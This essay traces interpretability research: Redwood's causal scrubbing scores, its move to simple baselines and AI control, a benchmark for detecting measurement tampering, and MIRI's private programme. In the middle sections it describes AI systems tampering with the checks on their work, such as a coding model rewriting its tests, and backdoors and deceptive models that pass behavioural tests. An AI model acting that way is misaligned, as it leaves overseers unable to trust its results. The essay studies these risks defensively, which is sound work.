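loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − model loss) ÷ (baseline loss − model loss)

In an invented example, if the model's loss is 3.0, the baseline is 4.0 and the scrubbed model's loss is 3.6, the loss recovered is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 1.0, or 40%. If the baseline were 5.0, the same explanation of the same model would score 1 − 0.6 ÷ 2.0, or 70%, so a reader has to know the baseline to interpret the score. The score is also not a true share, because it can be negative or greater than 100%.

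The score also depends on how detailed the explanation is. An explanation in which every part of the model is important permits no replacements, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. Adding a mostly correct detail permits more replacements and usually lowers the score a little, because few details are perfectly correct. A vague explanation that scores 90% may therefore be less useful than a precise one that scores 80%.

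### Scores for the bracket checker

Redwood first tried the method on a three-layer model that it had trained to tell whether a string of up to 40 brackets was balanced. The model was almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and no bracket closes before it opens. In earlier, unpublished work, Redwood had concluded that two attention heads compared the counts and another checked the nesting.

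| Explanation | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and a third checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, with details of how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same as the 93% version, with details of how the nesting head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
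| Both sets of details together | 1.22 | 72% |

Redwood got the baseline loss of 4.30 by shuffling the right answers at random. The first explanation was wrong about what the counting heads did, but it still scored 88%. The researchers couldn't have told from that score that they had missed the check on the first bracket, but they already suspected it from the heads' outputs.

The 72% score can also make the most detailed explanation look much better than it is. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance would have a loss of about 0.57. That is less than half the explanation's loss, and would score 87% on the same scale. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scrubbed model assigns high probability to its wrong answers, which the loss penalizes heavily. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with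 74% for calling every string unbalanced, so the explanation did capture something real.

### Scores for induction heads

In its second test, Redwood checked an explanation of induction heads that other researchers already accepted. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

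On the standard account, this takes two steps. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "ley" is marked as following "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the token marked as following "urs" and copies it. The query is what the head searches for, the key is what the query is matched against, and the value is what the head copies.

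*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how Redwood tested this on a two-layer model with no MLPs, using web text that ended in tokens where induction is often helpful. The model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text, which served as the baseline. The standard explanation of the heads' values recovered 90% of the difference, the explanation of their keys 79%, and the explanation of their queries 51%. Tested together, the three explanations recovered 35%.

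The researchers then improved the explanation by trying to work out what it had left out.

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the average attention that first-layer heads pay to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Lets the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed when forming queries and keys | 91% |
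| Goes back to the 76% version, but describes three of those heads by a simple rule when forming queries | 86% |

The simple rule was that those three heads behave as though they always attend to the current token. The researchers preferred the 86% version to the 91% one because it was more specific, but they didn't consider it fully specific or fully understandable to a person.

These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for brackets, because this baseline removed only the induction heads' contribution. But the progress from 35% to 86% shows causal scrubbing working as Redwood intended. The researchers used it to find that the familiar explanation was badly incomplete and to check whether each revision helped.

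The researchers wrote that the 35% score hadn't surprised them much. They had asked some of the people who developed the standard account to guess the score, and the guesses were roughly right. Specialists evidently already knew that the standard account left a lot out.

### Scoring the indirect object circuit again

Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who had found the indirect object circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He measured how much of the gap between the two names' logits survived, rather than loss recovered as Redwood defined it. When he scrubbed only the attention heads and left every MLP working, as the original study had, the circuit preserved 50% of the gap. When he also restricted the paths through the MLPs and kept only the direct connections between heads in the circuit, it preserved 22%.

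These are much lower than the 87% in the paper. Variengien thought one reason was that causal scrubbing used activations from other sentences, which did more damage than using averages. Another was that it tests connections as well as components. In the original test, a head in the circuit could still use information that reached it by a route the explanation left out.

His results varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test, but the average over 100 sentences was accurate to within about 11 points either way. He suspected that different names triggered different mechanisms in the model. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's main claims. In his view, the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of connections to look at, but many others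 also mattered and were hard to describe briefly.

### How Redwood read the scores

In 2022 Redwood Research still hoped to apply the method to larger models and expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work. It described the explanation of the bracket model as reasonably but not completely accurate.

Shlegeris remembers the scores very differently. On the podcast he says the team applied the method to various published explanations, found the numbers "pretty unimpressive", and was shaken because it had believed some of the explanations were good. In a review posted beneath the causal scrubbing article, he called its main contribution "negative results about interpretability" and said these results led Redwood to leave the field a few months later.

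Shlegeris wrote a third account, which falls between these two, a few months after the article. His biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He recalled figures "like 20% and 50%" for induction and brackets, lower than the ones Redwood published. If they had been 95%, he would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct. With the lower scores, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough to help with alignment or so incomplete as to be useless.

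This comment fits the evidence best, since no one had established how high an explanation must score to be useful. His later, more confident reading is probably based partly on other experience, including a study by Ryan Greenblatt that Redwood never published.

### How small models choose between "is" and "was"

Greenblatt wanted to know how a small language model computes whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". The study has no paper, so the only public evidence is what Shlegeris and Greenblatt said about it on their podcast years later.

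Greenblatt studied models with two to four layers and rewrote each one as a sum of terms. First-order terms captured the effect of individual words on the prediction, second-order terms the effect of pairs, and so on. To invent an example, a first-order term might capture that "yesterday" favours "was", and a second-order term might correct for that effect being weaker after "since". He then tried to work out what each term did and which ones he could simplify or drop, and read an enormous amount of web text in the process.

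Greenblatt found many small heuristics. For instance, the model might attend a little more to a word if it was capitalised, while something else subtracted part of that effect. Higher-order terms adjusted the lower-order ones, and an MLP added contributions that followed no obvious pattern. He said he saw no clear way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics "except by training a machine learning model".

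The study is interesting because Greenblatt didn't choose a behaviour that was easy to explain. Choosing between "is" and "was" accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, and almost anything in the text might help predict the right word. He thinks interpretability researchers tend to choose easy behaviours and then highlight whichever parts of the model are easiest to understand. They may correctly find one mechanism and present it as the explanation without checking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. This criticism partly applies to the indirect object circuit, although its discoverers did measure how much it accounted for and reported what it left out.

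Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that the problem is fundamental. A neural network may have no natural units above its basic arithmetic, in which case any simpler description would lose a lot. Biologists can talk about proteins because the atoms in a protein are attached and so interact far more with each other than with anything else. Greenblatt added that even proteins aren't always a good level of description, and that he wasn't saying there was no hope.

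This evidence is hard to weigh. Nobody else can inspect the data or look for any pattern Greenblatt missed. By the time he described the work, he had forgotten many of the details. He called some of his choices dumb, said his approach was probably not the right one, and had made the most progress on models built to suit his method. His experience is a reason to doubt that a compact explanation of this behaviour is easy to find, but it can't show that none exists.

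### What a low score can mean

Some readers thought causal scrubbing might be too strict. One, who was writing a glossary of mechanistic interpretability, welcomed the method but worried that its standard for what counts as a circuit was too high. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements at once, so several small errors can add up to a bad score even if each part of the explanation is nearly right. This happened in the induction results, where parts that scored 51%, 79% and 90% combined to give 35%.

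However, another researcher applied the method to an explanation of how a toy model does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) and found that the explanation held up quite well. So the method's strictness alone doesn't account for the low scores elsewhere.

A low score may also mean that the explanation is wrong. In that case the test has correctly rejected it, and a better explanation might exist. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges the same limitation in a closely related method, where researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss a structure that is there. Redwood's work on induction heads partly supports this view, since the score more than doubled after the team investigated further. But part of the gain came from counting more of the model as relevant, which made the explanation longer and harder to follow.

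Redwood's scores all come from small models, so they can't show whether larger models are easier to explain. Larger models might be easier if they learn clean rules where small ones rely on crude shortcuts. Greenblatt's impression is that they are easier in some ways but mostly not.

Redwood Research pointed out that causal scrubbing can also be too lenient. If two features of the input nearly always occur together, an explanation that names the wrong one will score almost as well as the right one, as happened with the first bracket. If an explanation ignores parts of the model that work against the right answer, scrubbing those parts can improve performance and hide other omissions. And if a component tracks a continuous quantity, hardly any two inputs will match exactly, which leaves little to swap. Redwood thought an adversary could help by adding whatever details changed an explanation's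 score the most.

A good average can also hide errors. Suppose the full model's scores for the right and wrong names differ by 3 in one sentence and 4 in another, while the circuit alone produces gaps of 5 and 2. Both average 3.5, although the circuit is off by 2 each time. The indirect object circuit does much worse when researchers compare it with the full model sentence by sentence. Redwood preferred averages because matching every output would mean explaining the model's random quirks too. That is reasonable for explaining why a model usually succeeds, but a safety researcher may care most about the rare sentences where it fails.

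*Interpretability Science*, a critical blog post, objects that loss recovered is a single number without a baseline. Redwood could compare a score of 72% only with the two ends of its scale. The score would mean more if researchers also knew what to expect from, say, randomly chosen explanations of the same length.

Shlegeris's phrase "negative results" fits some of the explanations better than it fits interpretability as a whole. A score of 35% is strong evidence that the standard account of induction heads doesn't fully explain that model. But the scores are closer to inconclusive about the approach, because the field was young and nobody had tested explanations this strictly before, so first attempts would probably have scored poorly even if good explanations existed. The scores do show that a plausible explanation backed by a few successful experiments can be much less complete than it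 looks, which should lower confidence in explanations that nobody has scored.

### Later work on scoring explanations

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. In his review, Shlegeris said this was because the method is tedious to implement, it makes people's explanations look bad, and he thinks the field isn't very concerned with whether its explanations are faithful. The method can also be slow, because in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Someone who replied to his review listed a few more uses, mostly on toy models, and agreed that the discouraging scores were part of the problem.

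The field didn't settle on another standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of interpretability research, found that most studies still relied on ad hoc evaluations, which Redwood had complained about in 2022.

Researchers at Stanford were already developing a similar method, causal abstraction, when Redwood published. They also swap activations between inputs, but they make the same swap in the explanation and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. Redwood only made swaps that should leave performance unchanged. It is unclear how often the two methods would disagree about an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalises the theory and proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which the paper defines as finding understandable algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model.

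*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to supplying the comparisons that Redwood's scale lacked. It replaces a single score with a set of statistical tests of whether a circuit has the properties it should. One published circuit passed the test for having no unnecessary parts. Removing 20% of the connections from two others made little difference to how well they imitated the model, so published circuits can include unnecessary connections as well as miss necessary ones.

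The indirect object task has become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study when GPT-2 small gets an answer wrong, partly because there was so much earlier work to compare with. This popularity makes the task harder to use for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts and cites specific heads from the literature, although it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An agent that remembers the published circuit could reproduce it without examining the model, and researchers could then learn nothing about the agent's skill from a high score for matching it.

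Shlegeris has lost interest in measuring faithfulness because he doubts that anyone can produce a very faithful explanation of a realistic model. He now thinks researchers who work with a model's internals should show that their technique helps with a practical task, such as noticing when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to check it.

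## Simple baselines and Redwood's decision to leave interpretability

Shlegeris began to insist on practical tasks while Redwood was leaving interpretability. Low causal scrubbing scores had already shaken the researchers' confidence in it, but even a partial explanation can be worth having if no other method works. In December 2022 they began asking what they needed interpretability for, and during 2023 they found that simpler methods were often enough. They also found a different kind of research that they preferred.

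### The December 2022 reconsideration

In December 2022 Redwood was running REMIX, a bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability. During a week's holiday from the course, Shlegeris wondered whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He thought about what it means to understand a model and what to conclude when explanations score badly. On the podcast he recorded with Greenblatt, he remembers growing more and more sceptical.

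Greenblatt, who was probably away that week, remembers a slower change. He thinks both of them were already much more pessimistic before the bootcamp. Redwood hadn't improved on the best existing work, and that work no longer looked very good. He also felt the literature had led him to overestimate how well researchers understood models, though he concedes Redwood may not have read the papers carefully enough.

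Redwood's researchers then tried to specify how interpretability would be useful. They looked for problems that nobody could solve without using a model's internals, and asked what they should try first on each. It was usually something other than an explanation a person could read. Greenblatt recalls that for any specific problem there was very often "an easier route".

Suppose developers want to know when a model is lying. They could try to work out how the model represents the truth and trace how it comes to say something else. Or they could give it many true and false statements, record its activations, and train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers, a weighted sum of the activations. The probe might work well even if nobody learned why.

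This argument compares only the first steps of each approach, and the one that is easier to start might still fail. The probe needs statements correctly labelled as lies, which developers may not have for a model that is good at deceiving them. So Redwood still had to find out how much the easy methods could achieve.

### Looking for tasks where internals should help

In the first half of 2023, the team looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give an advantage over black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. It tried to identify features of future AI systems that would make black-box methods fail, then build test cases with those features.

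In one of these projects, Redwood wanted to detect backdoors as they activated. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Greenblatt says the team started with complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and then found that simple baselines did better. The team was slow to find this out, partly because the existing literature was confusing.

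Judging from the podcast, this was Redwood's only direct comparison between simple methods and ones that grew out of its interpretability work. Greenblatt gives no scores and doesn't name the baselines, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or whether a better version of the complicated methods would have beaten the baselines. The result gave Redwood a good reason to try simple methods first, but it is weak evidence for anyone else.

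The team was looking for tasks on which black-box methods were bound to fail. Shlegeris thinks this search was a step in the right direction but regrets that it led to strange and abstract test cases. He now thinks the team should have settled for tasks on which using a model's internals seemed likely to help, whatever the reason.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

Redwood published more about another of these projects in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The paper is about AI systems that make a bad result look good by interfering with several of the measurements people use to check the systems' work. For instance, a coding model that earns rewards for passing tests might rewrite the tests.

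The researchers built four datasets. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the "trusted" part of each dataset, the measurements always agree with the true answer. The untrusted part also contains fake positives, where every measurement indicates success but the true answer is failure. A detection method can learn from the texts and measurements, but it never sees the true answers for the untrusted part. Developers could be in this position if they understood an AI system while it imitated people, but no longer understood what it was doing once they trained it to get results.

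| Dataset | What the model reads | What should be true | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The diamond is still there | The vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | A story by GPT-4 about an AI's plan to reach a profit target | The money is really in the account | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | 3,825 | 13% |
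| Text properties | A text and a list of conditional instructions for rewriting it | The last condition holds | Whether the new text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | A program, its description and its test cases | The program is correct | The test results | 113,560 | 4.5% |

The researchers designed the tampering into the examples, so no AI system did it of its own accord. In one of the vault programs, the protector rewrites the vault's code to report the right shine and description whatever is inside. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

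A detector gives each example a score, which should be higher for real successes than for fake ones. Roger and colleagues measured the chance that it ranks a random pair correctly:

AUROC = P(score of a real positive > score of a fake positive)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Suppose a detector scores two real positives 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake ones 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in three of the four pairs of one real and one fake, so the AUROC is 0.75.

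Roger and his co-authors first trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They hoped that a model would have to represent the tampering internally to predict a false reading, and that a detector could use that representation. The models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive with an AUROC of 0.93 for the diamonds and 0.91 for the stories, but only 0.75 for the text properties and 0.80 for the programs.

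One simple baseline was to train a model on the trusted examples and hope that what it learned would carry over to the others. The other was to use the measurement predictor unchanged and hope it would be less confident about fake successes than about real ones.

Most of the more ambitious methods trained a linear probe on the predictor's activations. The simplest of these trained the probe on trusted examples only. Three others used more of the data:

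- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** A failed attempt at tampering often leaves the measurements in disagreement, as when the vault has the right hardness but the wrong shine. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where every measurement was positive.
- **Dirtiness probing.** They trained a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes would look less like the trusted ones than real successes did.
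- **Probing after concept erasure.** Real and fake successes have identical measurements, so information about the measurements can't separate them. The researchers removed this information before training a probe on the trusted examples. They found the direction *n*, of length one, along which the average activation differs between positive and negative cases, and replaced each vector of activations *z* with *z* − (*z* · *n*)*n*.

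They also tried exclusion fine-tuning, which trains the predictor without part of the training signal on suspect examples. The aim was for the predictor to base its overall prediction on the truth rather than on signs of tampering.

### How well the simple methods worked

For the diamonds, four of these five methods beat both baselines. To see how much room for improvement was left, Roger and colleagues compared them with a probe trained on the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The four methods come close to that probe according to the paper's summary table, but none of them does according to its main text.

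On the stories, the probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, and nothing else came near it. Probing for evidence of tampering did best among the other methods, while the baselines either failed or tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On text properties, the tampering and dirtiness probes again beat the baselines but fell well short of the probe trained on the true answers. On the programs, none of the new methods beat the baselines, which surprised the researchers.

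They couldn't tell whether the methods or the datasets caused the weaker results. In the text and program datasets, a failed attempt at tampering never leaves strong evidence, and the models weren't very good at predicting the measurements.

On the podcast, Greenblatt says that "really simple methods worked best" and did better than he had expected. This can be misleading, because on three of the four datasets the simplest baselines lost to methods that were also simple but used the model's internals. Redwood had therefore found the kind of task it was looking for, where internals helped, and had got the benefit without explaining how the model worked.

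The benchmark's main comparison didn't include a method that relied on explanations, so it can't show that such a method would have done worse. The researchers also didn't train any system to avoid detection. A capable AI system that loses reward whenever a probe catches it might learn to tamper in ways the probe misses, and Roger and his co-authors recommended testing this. If probes fail such a test, a deeper understanding of the model might be worth the effort.

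Greenblatt had also expected the project to be easy, but the team spent a long time finding datasets it liked, and he blames himself for not accepting simpler ones. He still likes the general direction. Shlegeris remembers only a few later papers that cited the benchmark. One was on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's imperfect answers. He guesses that this paper got about a thousand times as much attention as Redwood's project, and it used simpler methods and settings. Greenblatt attributes much of that attention to promotion.

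### Ajeya Cotra's question

For years Shlegeris had given talks about what he would do if a company were about to build very powerful AI and would accept some delay or cost to make it safer. He wanted to know how to minimise the chance of an AI takeover using whatever was available at the time. In one meeting, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, suggested spending the last 20 minutes on what he and Greenblatt would do if they had to align AIs right now.

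Greenblatt kept working on the question afterwards, first for two weeks and then for about two months, until it was practically his full-time job. Some of this work was far from safety techniques, such as his attempt to estimate how quickly AI progress might speed up once AI systems did the research.

He and Shlegeris noticed that nearly all the promising measures they could describe clearly worked by making it impossible for an AI system to do certain things, detecting attempts to do them, or using checks and balances. Such measures can work even if the AI lacks good intentions, and many of them don't require anyone to explain its internals. Redwood generalised the idea as AI control.

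Control also made progress easier to measure. Researchers could try a safeguard, see how much it reduced the risk in a test, and improve it. Greenblatt now thinks they somewhat overrated this advantage, but it was probably attractive after their explanations of models had scored so poorly. The first control study took about four months, with two or three people working on it on average. Shlegeris thinks they were lucky to find a setting so easy to study.

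Neither of them gives a date for Cotra's question, but the control paper came out in late 2023, after two months of planning and four months of work, so the question came no later than about the middle of that year. Roger and colleagues published their benchmark in August, so its final results probably didn't prompt the planning, although Redwood may have seen earlier ones. The two projects seem to have overlapped, with control becoming more attractive as the search for uses of model internals dragged on.

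Redwood also considered how well the work suited it. Shlegeris thinks that he and Greenblatt are good at anticipating how AI development will go and at deciding which compromises to make when time is short and a company is being reckless. Ambitious interpretability research makes little use of these skills, because it aims for a success so complete that most of those compromises become unnecessary. Redwood chose the field in 2021 partly because Shlegeris was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which he now considers a poor reason.

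A team can have good reason to leave a field that is still valuable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose interpretability has a 5% chance of eliminating 80% of the risk from AI, an expected reduction of 4%. If one more small team raises that chance to 5.1%, it adds an expected reduction of 0.08%. Suppose the same team could instead work on control, with a 20% chance of cutting the risk by 2%, an expected reduction of 0.4%. The team should move to control because it would contribute five times as much there, even though interpretability as a whole is worth 50 times what the team added to it.

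### What Redwood said in 2023 and what it says now

Redwood doesn't seem to have announced that it was leaving interpretability, and what its researchers wrote in 2023 was milder than what they say now. In April 2023, Shlegeris published *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, a plan for his next year. He described his work as "blue-sky alignment research into novel alignment techniques" and wondered which subject he might master so well that an AI company would be delighted to hire him. His examples included mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model reaches a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason, and interpretability, so he evidently hadn't ruled out a future in that field.

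Outsiders had to guess why Redwood had stopped working on interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote that people with a specific goal were probably better off without interpretability, and he suspected that Redwood had stopped for this reason. His guess agrees with what Greenblatt and Shlegeris said later.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is the best record of their views at the time. It is a written discussion they had with Habryka and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. It came out on 1 December, around the time the control paper appeared. Greenblatt began by calling himself "somewhat skeptical" of attempts to reverse-engineer models piece by piece, and thought current work was very far from useful.

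He still considered the field "a reasonable bet to put some resources in". He wanted researchers to either measure directly how useful their work was becoming or use interpretability for a task and compare the results with those of other methods. He was willing to support the field for a while even if other methods did better, much as a government might subsidise a young industry, as long as somebody eventually made the comparison.

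On the podcast, which Redwood published in January 2026 about five months after recording it, Shlegeris and Greenblatt are harsher. Shlegeris says they should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically", and Greenblatt finds this reasonable. Shlegeris is still comparing interpretability with an alternative. He thinks Redwood should have spent the time working out what the overall safety plan ought to be, because it would have reached its later ideas sooner. After two years of successful work on control, the time spent on interpretability probably looks like a bigger loss than it did in 2023.

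Greenblatt and Shlegeris also blame mistakes in how they did the research, which would have hurt Redwood in any field. Greenblatt says they had poor judgement about when to give up and how to get a rough first version working. Shlegeris wishes they had behaved more like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting what they saw.

About two years after *A freshman year during the AI midgame* appeared, Greenblatt, a Redwood colleague, commented that Redwood was doing less blue-sky research and concentrating on making very straightforward strategies work, particularly in control. He isn't sure this is entirely good, and wonders whether Redwood has "overcorrected" and now takes on too few projects that would obviously matter a great deal if they succeeded. If a few research projects account for most of the benefit, an organisation that always picks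 the feasible option may miss all of them.

Two of the ambitious projects he would like to see involve looking inside models. Future systems may reason in strings of numbers that don't correspond to words, and he thinks researchers might train a decoder to translate them. He would also like to know how models make decisions when pursuing a goal. He points out that scientists can learn how crows make decisions without knowing how a crow's neurons work. His pessimism is mainly about explanations built up from a network's smallest parts.

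### The current dispute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that observing a model's behaviour is least reliable when developers are looking for deceit, since a deceptive model would try to pass the test. He compared it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. If he is right, simple black-box methods could win every comparison on honest models and still fail on deceptive ones, which matter most. Probes are less vulnerable to this objection because they read the model's internals.

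Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" for AI models that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and many other faults. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The sparse autoencoder was an important step towards this. It breaks a model's activations down into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total.

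Amodei's optimism comes especially from newer work that traces how these features interact, and from tests that use interpretability to find faults in models. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. Amodei admits that even a complete map of this kind wouldn't reduce any risk until somebody found a use for it.

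His most practical evidence comes from an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Greenblatt is less impressed by Anthropic's work on audits like this one. As he understands it, the researchers noticed which individual features were active and never needed a detailed explanation of the model. He suspects that much weaker tools, which somebody could have built fairly quickly, would have worked in every case so far. Researchers could test this by giving equally skilled teams the same flawed model and different tools. One team could have only the model's outputs, another could add probes, and a third could add features. Greenblatt warns that, without very good benchmarks, it is hard to show that a complicated method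 beats a simple one. If every team found an easy flaw within minutes, the test would show little about how the tools compare on harder flaws.

It is also unclear what the features found by sparse autoencoders represent. In a comment on the 2023 discussion, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals using 50 general variables, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might produce a "giraffe" feature because the data contain many giraffes, even though the part of the model that draws has no variable for giraffes. If he is right, a feature labelled "deception" could indicate only that a text is about deception.

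Sam Marks, who has since worked on audits at Anthropic, replied with an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model, then on the same model with its learned weights replaced by random numbers. If features came mainly from the data, both sets should have looked meaningful. But the features from the random model were much worse. Most showed no pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single word or word fragment. This suggests that features reflect something the model has learned, although it doesn't prove that the model uses them as their labels imply.

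In the same comments, Wentworth and Rohin Shah discussed how complete an explanation has to be. Wentworth agreed that something like Greenblatt's figure of 99% was a sensible everyday standard, but thought researchers could make useful progress without explaining a whole model. They would look for a small set of internal variables that almost completely determines some later part of the computation, and ignore everything else. Shah replied that interpretability researchers were already trying to do this. He said it was hard, and that even for one piece of a model's behaviour they couldn't recover 99% of the loss with a reasonably small explanation.

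Nanda still works on interpretability but has lowered his ambitions for it. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In July 2025 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. Redwood's position is close to his. Greenblatt says that he and Nanda mostly agree, and Shlegeris believes interpretability research is still worthwhile, though for different reasons from the ones that drew him to it.

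Greenblatt disagrees more sharply with Amodei, largely about timing. Greenblatt thinks mechanistic interpretability is very unlikely to solve most safety problems, given its past rate of progress and how soon people at Anthropic expect powerful AI, and he fears that the company is relying on it too heavily. Amodei describes a race that interpretability could lose. He wrote in 2025 that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but he estimated that the brain scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035. He wants more researchers to join the field and governments to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability another year or two to catch up.

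## MIRI's 2017 research programme, ended on its leaders' judgement

Amodei fears that interpretability will be ready too late. MIRI's leaders came to a similar view of their own main research programme in December 2020, after nearly four years of work. They had kept the technical results private, so outsiders can judge the decision to end the programme only from what the leaders wrote about its prospects over time.

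### What MIRI disclosed

When MIRI (2017) announced in its December fundraising appeal that it would try out more of its ideas in software, it warned donors in a footnote that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work". It hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers.

Nate Soares described the programme more fully in November 2018. The ideas came from him, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun an earlier version of the work about three years before. Their largest ambition was to replace gradient descent with a new method of optimisation, the process by which a computer searches for a good solution. Soares wanted the new method to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but he didn't expect it to be as fast or convenient as existing methods, and he warned that it would not soon be used for tasks like sorting pictures of cats.

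MIRI also hoped to make parts of an AI system's thinking transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. It planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had studied in software.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with strict types. Types specify what kind of data each piece of a program takes in and gives back, and the computer rejects a program whose pieces don't fit together. These checks gave people working on very abstract ideas some quick feedback. MIRI also recruited Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer.

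A program can pass these checks without being useful for alignment. Soares judged progress by what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but by 20 he had learned the mathematical concepts that resolved his confusion. He hoped to do the same for words like "optimisation" and "aiming" as applied to AI. He admitted that the evidence of such progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

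### How it differed from agent foundations

MIRI's published mathematical work, called agent foundations, had the same purpose. It began with an agenda that MIRI published in 2014. Traditional theories of decision-making put a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment, as if the agent were a person playing a video game. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself.

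MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists logical uncertainty among the problems this raises. A reasoner with limited time needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and MIRI's work on logical induction provided one. Soares valued that work because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle. An outside review, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), describes agent foundations as finding places where current models of agents fail and trying to improve those models.

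| | Agent foundations | Research directions begun in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Mathematics | Software experiments guided by theory |
| People MIRI needed | An unusual kind of mathematician | Good engineers as well as mathematicians |
| Results | Partly published | Private |
| Change MIRI announced | Team to leave, June 2024 | Work scaled back, December 2020 |

The two lines were similar enough that Soares thought anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either. He said that while concentrating on the new programme, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem from agent foundations, which is about how an AI system could trust a successor it builds. He promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Outsiders could have checked that claim, which was rarely possible for this programme, but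 the paper isn't among the public work that MIRI highlighted at the end of 2020.

### Private by default

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be but doesn't make the calculation faster. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but researchers relied on it heavily when they developed machine learning. MIRI should publish widely if its ideas were like interval arithmetic, but publishing might do harm if they were like probability theory. Soares thought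 it was very difficult to know in advance which they were.

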